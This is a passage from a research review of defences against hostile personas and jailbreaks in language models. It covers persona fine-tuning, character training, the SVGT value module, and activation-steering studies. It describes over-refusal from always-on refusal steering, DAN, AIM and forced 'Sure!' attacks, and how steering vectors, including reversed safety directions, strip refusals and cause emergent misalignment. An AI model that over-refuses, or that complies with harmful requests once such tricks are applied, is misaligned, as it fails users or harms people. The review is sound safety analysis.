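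This fits the high rates of harmful answers that Lu and colleagues got from personas in the system prompt, but they didn't compare those with personas in the user's message. A direct test would try the same hostile persona in each position, before and after training the model on the hierarchy. If the argument is right, training should make the persona less effective in the user's message and more effective in the system prompt.

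### Training on corrected answers

While ranking decides whether a model plays a persona at all, Shen and colleagues trained models to play the persona without giving harmful answers. To do this, they had a language model revise each harmful answer that their search had found, using the judge's explanation of why it was harmful and UNESCO's principles of global citizenship. The average harm score fell from 0.662 to 0.299 on the debate topics and from 0.717 to 0.252 on the news topics.

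They then fine-tuned the five open models to produce these revised answers when given the persona and the topic. Next they applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for answers under a harmful persona.

| Model | Harm, untrained | Harm, fine-tuned | Harm, DPO | Faithfulness, untrained | Faithfulness, fine-tuned | Faithfulness, DPO |
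|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.619 | 0.369 | 0.373 | 0.809 | 0.728 | 0.737 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.647 | 0.394 | 0.357 | 0.816 | 0.769 | 0.734 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.574 | 0.251 | 0.176 | 0.789 | 0.671 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.420 | 0.268 | 0.198 | 0.639 | 0.649 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.616 | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.842 | 0.635 | 0.580 |

Fine-tuning lowered harm in every model, by between 0.152 (Qwen3-8B) and 0.371 (Qwen3-14B). Faithfulness to the role fell in four of the five models, and it mostly fell furthest where harm did. Qwen3-14B lost 0.207 points of faithfulness, while Qwen3-8B gained 0.010. DPO usually lowered both harm and faithfulness further, but it changed almost nothing on Gemma3-4B.

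Some of this trade-off is unavoidable, because a faithful portrayal of a hateful character includes some contempt. But harm fell more than faithfulness did in all five models, which suggests that much of the contempt wasn't needed to express the character's values.

The fine-tuned models still scored far above their level without a persona (0.245 against 0.026 for Qwen3-14B), partly because the revisions they imitated weren't harmless. Training on a better reviser's output would probably lower the scores.

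The training had no obvious side effects. In the two Gemma models, toxicity on a standard test without personas fell slightly, and instruction-following scores rose by about two points. Shen and colleagues don't report running their search for harmful personas on the fine-tuned models, so it is less clear how the models would do against a new attack.

### Separate settings for safety and character

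Because of the trade-off, Shen and colleagues also trained a version that lets the operator choose how safe the answers are and how well they keep to the persona. Each training example had a label from 1 to 5 for each. The examples included harmful answers in character, revised answers, and answers the model gave without seeing the persona. After training, the operator sets the two labels and the model writes an answer to match. The results for five of the 25 label combinations in Qwen3-14B follow.

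| Persona setting | Safety setting | Measured adherence to persona | Measured safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.360 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.881 | 0.548 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.729 | 0.747 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.181 | 0.986 |

The settings work, but they aren't independent. With the persona setting fixed at 5, raising the safety setting from 1 to 5 lowers measured adherence from 0.955 to 0.675. With both at 5, the model is slightly safer and slightly more in character than the ordinary fine-tuned version. For Llama3.1-8B, the safety setting changes measured safety by only 0.06.

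Shen and colleagues measure the benefit by plotting the answers from all the settings by safety and adherence and calculating the area that the best ones cover. For Gemma3-12B this area is 27.5% larger than for the revised answers. The comparison favours the controllable model, because several answers together can cover more area than a single answer of the same quality. An answer with safety 0.8 and adherence 0.5 covers 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A second answer with the two scores swapped also covers 0.40, and the two overlap in 0.25, so together they cover 0.55. That is over a third more than either covers alone, though neither answer is better than the other.

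A safety setting that goes down to 1 is open to misuse, especially since about 47% of the training examples were faithful answers with one of the two lowest safety labels. Shen and colleagues reply that the lowest setting only restores what the untrained model does under the same persona, and that an explicit setting is easier to audit than a cleverly worded prompt. They also suggest that operators could fix the setting at a medium or high level. This would stop users from lowering it, but not an operator who wants the hostile persona.

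Leaving out the unsafe examples raised one model's measured safety at the lowest safety setting from 0.406 to 0.689 and lowered its adherence from 0.939 to 0.775, much as choosing a safer setting would have.

### Training on principles that not everyone shares

The objection that UNESCO's principles aren't culturally neutral matters more for training than for judging. If the principles are used only to score answers, a critic can rescore the same answers with another list. But a trained model has learned to write according to the principles, so changing them means training it again. Shen and colleagues' reply that other researchers could substitute their own principles is therefore weaker for training. They admit that a fixed definition of harm may introduce bias into the training.

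In one of their examples, the persona descends from officers of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's army, and sees German rearmament as a debt to his ancestors. He is asked whether a German naval shipbuilder should be listed on the stock exchange. At the lowest safety setting, he says that critics should tremble before German dominance. With both settings at 3, he still supports the listing, but he also argues that a strong defence industry is "compatible with upholding human rights and international cooperation".

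The character no longer makes threats, but it now also supports international cooperation, which goes beyond removing harm. The results by value also suggest this broader change, since harm decreased most on topics about universalism and benevolence, the values closest to the principles.

A narrower instruction to remove only contempt, threats and calls for violence might avoid this. Shen and colleagues didn't test one, so it's unclear how much harm it would remove.

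### The same answer with and without a persona

Training can also aim to make a model give the same answer with or without a persona in the prompt. Shen and colleagues trained their controllable model partly this way, using 1,500 answers that the base model had given without seeing a persona. These answers taught the model to ignore the persona when the persona setting is 1 and the safety setting is 5.

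Qwen3-14B learned this well at those settings. It scored 0.181 for faithfulness to the persona, almost the same as the untrained model scores with no persona (0.176), and its answers were nearly harmless.

This is the right response to a jailbreak, but on a contested question it means ignoring a devout user's request for a devout point of view. Consistency is therefore a sensible target for refusals and a few basic commitments, such as not demeaning people, but not for opinions. The controllable model uses the operator's labels to determine when to ignore the persona. Without them, it would have to work out which kind of question it faces.

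### Training a stable character

Pang and colleagues tried to make a model's own character hold up against adversarial prompts. Their method, Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning, has Alibaba's Qwen3-Max write a detailed profile of a kind, honest and competent person. Qwen3-Max then answers questions as this person, and the target model learns to give the same answers. The training data never include the profile, so the model should learn the character as its default rather than as a part to play on request.

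The choice of questions matters, because many questions say nothing about character. An honest person and a con man would both name Paris as the capital of France. Asked whether they would lie to get a job, the honest person might say no 90% of the time and the con man 10%. If both characters were equally likely beforehand, a "no" raises the probability of the honest one to

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

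Pang and colleagues therefore took 609 questions from two personality tests and the World Values Survey. They also had Qwen3-Max turn these into everyday scenes, such as meeting new neighbours, so that the models they trained wouldn't merely learn to fill in questionnaires. Another 240 examples showed the character turning down harmful requests. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on ordinary chats and plain refusals of the same requests.

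The table shows the share of DAN-style attacks that succeeded. The first four are base models, with little or no post-training as assistants, and the last two are finished chat models.

| Model | Before training | Refusal training | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
| LRC-4B | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
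| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

Character training beat refusal training on three of the four base models but did worse on both chat models. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct it changed nothing. Pang and colleagues suggest that a chat model already has a settled character, so the training has to alter that character instead of building one from scratch. Their explanation fits the idea that post-training gives a model an Assistant character. The results also mean the method helps least on the models most people use.

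Character training showed its clearest advantage over refusal training when an attacker forced the answer to begin with a friendly "Sure!". Refusal training often teaches a model little more than how to begin a refusal, so this attack bypasses much of it. Across three sets of harmful requests, the attack succeeded against Llama3.1-8B 42.6% of the time after refusal training and 16.5% after character training. The character-trained model also fully answered 54% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 30% for the refusal-trained model.

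Pang and colleagues conclude that a character resists attacks better when it is trained into the weights than when it is given in a system prompt. On LRC-4B, the average attack success rate over all five sets was 33.0% with the profile as a system prompt and 18.8% after character training. But the character-trained model was also trained on 240 refusals, and the prompted model was not. Refusal training without a character lowered the rate to 22.2%, so most of the improvement over the prompt may come from the refusals.

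They also tested only whether the models resist harmful requests, not whether a model with a trained character can still play a villain in a story or whether its advice on ordinary dilemmas stays the same under a persona. A training method that made models refuse every role could score well on these tests.

### A separate module for values

The Stable Value Guidance Transformer (SVGT), from Chen and colleagues, adds a small trained network beside the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They argue that a value stored in the residual stream is fragile because every layer rewrites the stream. A separate module can keep its own standard of what is safe, however the prompt affects the rest of the model.

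The module works in a loop while the model writes:

1. It takes the activations at one layer, for example layer 20 of the 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, and compresses them into a list of at most 256 numbers. One part of the module looks at the current state alone. Another compares it with the prompt, because the same sentence can be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another.
2. A linear scorer turns the list into a risk score.
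3. If the score is above zero, the module calculates the change to the list that would lower it.
4. A generator turns this correction into five to ten "bridge tokens", which sit between the prompt and the answer. They aren't words, but the later layers can draw on them as they draw on the tokens of the prompt.
5. After every five tokens of the answer, the module repeats the calculation and blends the result into the bridge tokens, keeping 80% of the old values and adding 20% of the new ones.

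The correction in the third step has a familiar form. If s is the risk score and w lists the scorer's weights, then with the paper's default strength

correction = −(s / ‖w‖) × (w / ‖w‖)

If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the score is 2, the correction is −0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.24, −0.32). It changes the score by 3 × (−0.24) + 4 × (−0.32) = −2, bringing it to zero. ConVA and activation capping also calculate the smallest correction that reaches a threshold, but they apply it directly to the model's activations, whereas SVGT uses it only to help construct the bridge tokens. When Chen and colleagues added the correction to the residual stream instead, the harmful score on one benchmark was 13.3, compared with 7.8 for bridge tokens and 29.7 with no defence.

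The module's training had three stages. The module first learned to recognize harmful text in isolation, then to judge answers in light of their prompts. In the last stage, only the generator was trained, using pairs of prompts and safe answers, to imitate those answers while keeping the risk score low.

Chen and colleagues report that SVGT generally reduces harmful scores by over 70%. On WildGuard, a collection of prompts and answers with safety labels, the reduction was 72% to 89% across the four models. On a similar collection, BeaverTails, it was 74% for Mistral-7B but only 45% to 53% for the other three. Both sets of results come from the module's own scorer, which the bridge tokens had learned to satisfy, so they are weak evidence of whether the answers were safe.

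The better evidence comes from HarmBench, which supplied the 200 harmful requests in the reminder test and uses an independent classifier to decide whether an attack worked. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Reminder | DPO | SVGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 70.3% | 41.2% | 29.4% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.0% | 37.0% | 25.5% | 18.5% |
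| Mistral-7B | 77.2% | 38.8% | 35.5% | 17.2% |

SVGT lowered the success rate by 72% to 80% here, which is consistent with the headline figure. On 100 of the Llama prompts, four judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all put the rate at 63% to 67% without SVGT and 19% to 21% with it.

The refusal rates are less trustworthy, because a program measures them by counting phrases such as "I cannot". In one printed example, GPT-2 with SVGT answers a request for help destroying a historical artefact with "I cannot recommend it enough", then goes on about preserving artefacts. The paper lists this as a refusal. The answer is harmless, but the model seems more likely to have learned how refusals begin than to have recognized a bad request.

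The tested version of SVGT protects only a general notion of safety. Under a hedonist persona, Sarah's dilemma would probably get a risk score of zero or less, so SVGT would apply no correction and the persona would determine the advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators could swap in modules for other values, such as the norms of a particular culture, but they haven't built any.

The SVGT paper also includes no tests on hostile personas, since its HarmBench attacks used strings from an automated search. Role-play may be one of SVGT's weak points, because the paper reports that the scorer fails in about 10% of cases, particularly when multi-step reasoning or sophisticated role-play hides the harmful intent.

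## What do internal interventions cost, and where do they fail?

Strong steering makes a model's text worse, and even moderate steering can weaken its refusals or unintentionally change other behaviour. Among the defences described so far, ConVA without its gate did little better than guessing on an exam, while activation capping had no measurable side effects. Studies that steer models towards many different behaviours give a better idea of when to expect such effects.

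### Fifty behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits (e.g. extraversion), misaligned behaviours (e.g. deception), stock characters (e.g. a pirate), public figures (e.g. Marie Curie) and style rules (e.g. double spacing). For each behaviour, they used five prompts that call for it and five that call for something opposite or neutral, each with 20 questions. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 15.

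One study compared steering with telling the model to play the role. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Role prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting on general dispositions but much worse on roles that require knowledge. Bas and Novak argue this is because a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. Among style rules, steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for writing in capital letters.

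This mostly helps defenders, since honesty, compassion and security are dispositions, and defenders want to get the model out of a hostile role, not into a new one. But harmful dispositions were among the easiest to strengthen. Steering raised the hallucination score to more than 60 points above the score with prompting.

The ranking in the table seems to depend on the steering strength chosen. When Bas and Novak varied the strength, stock characters and style rules peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower. The paper also names fine-tuning as a third method but reports no scores for it, so the comparison covers only steering and prompting.

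### Too much steering

As the steering strength rose from 1 to 20, the target behaviour peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded. Coherence and relevance to the question kept falling, to nearly zero at the highest strengths. Averaged over all trials, steered answers scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted answers scored about 88 for coherence and 79 to 82 for relevance. The averages probably include strengths that no operator would choose, so they overstate how much coherence and relevance a well-tuned vector would lose.

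There seems to be no shortcut for finding the right strength. Across the 50 behaviours, the distance between the two groups of activations had almost no correlation with how well the vector worked (r = −0.045). Vectors made from more examples could, however, be applied more strongly before the text broke down.

A defence like ConVA pushes harder against more hostile prompts, so an extreme persona could drive it past the peak, where the answers would get worse and also express the value less.

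### From insecure code to harmful answers

Steering a model on one topic can also make it misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector, without any change to the weights, can cause the emergent misalignment that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. They then gave the tasks, without the answers, to both the original and the fine-tuned model and used the average difference between their activations as the steering vector. The vector therefore represents what the fine-tuning changed, not a contrast between a trait and its opposite. They added it to the original model at four layers while the model read a prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer.

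The test used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and 300 from HEx-PHI. An answer counted as misaligned if GPT-4o-mini judged it harmful and gave it more than 50 out of 100 for coherence. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on StrongREJECT for six models, each with its own vector.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
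| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all six models, steering with a vector derived from fine-tuning produced more misaligned answers than the fine-tuning itself. This was also true on HEx-PHI, where the steered rates ranged from 15% to 62%. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of misaligned answers in Qwen3.5-27B. Steering with a vector from fine-tuning on secure code produced no misaligned answers, and nearly all the answers were coherent, so the effect depends on what the fine-tuning taught.

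In a separate test with the vector added at the first 16 layers, the rate was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 0% at 5. Only four of the 313 answers at a strength of 5 were coherent, so the 0% doesn't mean the model had become safe again. The rates are also rough, since the paper reports both 23.3% and 33.6% for what appear to be the same settings on Qwen3.5-27B.

This may not be the broad misbehaviour that the paper's title suggests. Emergent misalignment usually means that a model gives alarming answers to innocent questions, and Cao and colleagues note that such a model may still refuse harmful requests. Their two benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so their results show only that a vector from one narrow task stopped models from refusing requests on many other subjects.

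### Harmless traits that weaken refusal

A vector can have this effect even if it doesn't come from harmful data. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness and self-awareness, then gave them harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Qwen2.5-14B normally complied with 4% of the requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. This is an extreme case. On plain requests, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points in either direction, but with a simple jailbreak the increase often exceeded 30 points.

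The main reason is geometric. Suppose that the refusal direction is r = (0, 1, 0) and that a model refuses when its projection onto r is above 3. A harmful request produces the activations (1, 4, 2), so the model refuses. The vector for openness is (2, −1.5, 0), which mostly points along the first entry but also partly against refusal. Adding it gives

(1, 4, 2) + (2, −1.5, 0) = (3, 2.5, 2)

and the model answers, although nobody intended to touch its refusals.

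In the real models, vectors for self-awareness and sycophancy pointed partly against refusal, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly towards it. Vectors that pointed towards refusal reduced successful jailbreaks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A vector for a bigoted trait can therefore make a model look safer on a jailbreak test.

In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effect on jailbreaks, though the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. In the smallest model, it explained almost none of the variation.

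In the example, removing the overlap leaves the vector (2, 0, 0), and the model refuses again. But in the five larger models, removing it reduced the average effect by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies several directions, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in a random direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The conference version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. Random directions barely overlap with the refusal direction, so some of the loss of refusals probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction.

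A better repair may be to search for the part of a steering vector that damages safety, instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* does this and removes that part, while requiring the vector to keep its intended effect and limiting false refusals. According to the paper, the harmful part contributes little to the intended effect.

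### When the developer steers for convenience

A developer's own steering vectors can make a model less safe, even if no attacker touches its activations. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to make models refuse fewer harmless requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a strict data format. Both worked, but on Llama-3-8B, the first vector raised harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5% while reducing refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%. On Llama-2-7B, the JSON vector raised harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%.

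Steering also made ordinary jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that could only send prompts succeeded on 77% of requests to Llama-2-7B without steering, and on 95% when the developer had steered the model to be compliant. Most of the change in the model's predictions came in the first few tokens of the answer, where the model usually starts either to refuse or to help.

The result matters for value vectors too, because Han and colleagues found that vectors taken from prompted answers contain a general tendency to comply. An operator who used one to protect benevolence could also weaken the model's refusals. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the model with and without a steering vector before release. They also tried deriving the compliance vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, which reduced the damage in preliminary tests.

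Steering can also harm behaviours other than refusal. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured the side effects. Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user and not pushing particular brands, got worse by up to 76%. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with left-leaning opinions, by 25% towards the right in one case and 28% towards the left in another. An operator trying to reduce invented facts could therefore also change which side a chatbot takes on contested questions.

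### Refusing everything

Adding the refusal direction to every input causes over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how severe this can be and proposed a way to avoid it. They tested on seven kinds of jailbreak and on safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Model | Defence | Attacks resisted (average) | Safe questions answered |
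|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48% | 92.4% |
| | Refusal direction on every input | 100% | 4.0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 92% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21% | 97.2% |
| | Refusal direction on every input | 100% | 71.6% |
| | AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25% | 82.0% |
| | Refusal direction on every input | 99% | 6.0% |
| | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79.2% |

A model that refuses every request is perfectly defended but useless. Qwen seems to do better than the other two models, but its score on school maths problems fell from 96% to 1%.

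One solution is to steer only when a request looks harmful. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using a separate classifier to flag unsafe inputs removed much of the loss in ability. But the result depends on how well the system detects harmful requests. CAST, which steers when the activations resemble those of harmful prompts, scored 0% on both maths tests in all three models that Sheng and colleagues tested, apparently because it mistook the maths problems for malicious requests.

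AlphaSteer has no on-off trigger. It learns a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activations themselves:

new activations = h + λΔh

Here h is the list of activations and λ sets the strength. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

To see how one matrix can do both, suppose that harmless prompts differ only in the first two of three dimensions, as in (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0), while a harmful prompt gives (3, 2, 2). A matrix that uses only the third entry, halves it and multiplies r by the result adds nothing to the harmless prompts and r to the harmful one. In a real model, harmless prompts vary a little in every dimension, so the method treats the dimensions in which they vary least as empty, and harmless prompts still get a small push.

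The method had little effect on the models' usefulness. Averaged over four tests, Llama's score went from 67.1 to 67.3, Qwen's from 77.6 to 75.9 and Gemma's from 63.8 to 62.4. The method also raised resistance to AIM, a well-known jailbreak that has the model play an amoral adviser, from 25% to 100% on Qwen and from 0% to 100% on Gemma. The weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of attacks written in code still succeeded.

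These numbers make AlphaSteer one of the better methods for reducing over-refusal, but all three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method also protects only against harmful requests, so it would probably do almost nothing to steer a hostile persona answering an ordinary dilemma. An operator could train the matrix on hostile personas instead, with a value vector in place of r, but Sheng and colleagues didn't test this.

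### Who can steer

Only whoever runs the model can steer it, so a chatbot's users cannot change the defence, but a business that rents the model through an API cannot apply it. Steering does not protect against someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model, because they can leave out the steering vector.

Someone who can steer a model towards safe behaviour can also steer it towards unsafe behaviour. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that reversing the sign of a safety direction may increase unsafe behaviour, and *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured the effect on two open models that normally refuse harmful requests. With a standard steering vector reversed, Qwen2.5-7B at least partly complied with 68% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 33%. A refinement that improved steering towards good behaviour also strengthened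 the reversed vector, raising these rates to 80% and 40%, so better steering methods seem to help attackers as well as defenders.

How much this adds to existing risks is debatable. Anyone who can steer a model can usually fine-tune it too, and Cao and colleagues needed a fine-tuned model to make their vector. But a vector is easy to share because it is small. Theirs for Qwen3.5-27B has 20,480 numbers (5,120 for each of four layers), while the model has about 27 billion weights.

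### One direction for each value

The linear representation hypothesis, on which most of these methods rely, is a local approximation that is good enough for a moderate push. If it were exactly true, pushing twice as far would express a value about twice as strongly. Experiments by Bas and Novak and by Cao and colleagues show that this holds only over a short range, after which both the target behaviour and the quality of the text decline.

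Refusal, the best-studied case, doesn't lie along a single direction either. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap with the refusal direction from harmless vectors, most of the damage those vectors caused remained. The same may be true of values. If benevolence takes one form towards a friend and another towards a stranger, a single vector would average the two and could miss a persona that undermines only one. Steering with several directions might help, but each added direction could also disturb something else.

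### Small open models

The evidence on side effects comes from open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the main tests of steering against hostile prompts used models with 7 to 70 billion. None of these studies steered a closed frontier model. Bas and Novak included GPT-4.1 in their comparison but could only prompt it.

It isn't clear which way the results would change in larger models. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive, because in the Qwen family a given overlap with the refusal direction had a greater effect in larger models. But the average change in the jailbreak rate didn't rise steadily with size in the test where the attacker dictated the opening of the answer. It was 13 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 21 for the 14-billion one and 13 for the 32-billion one. Even the largest of these is small by current standards.
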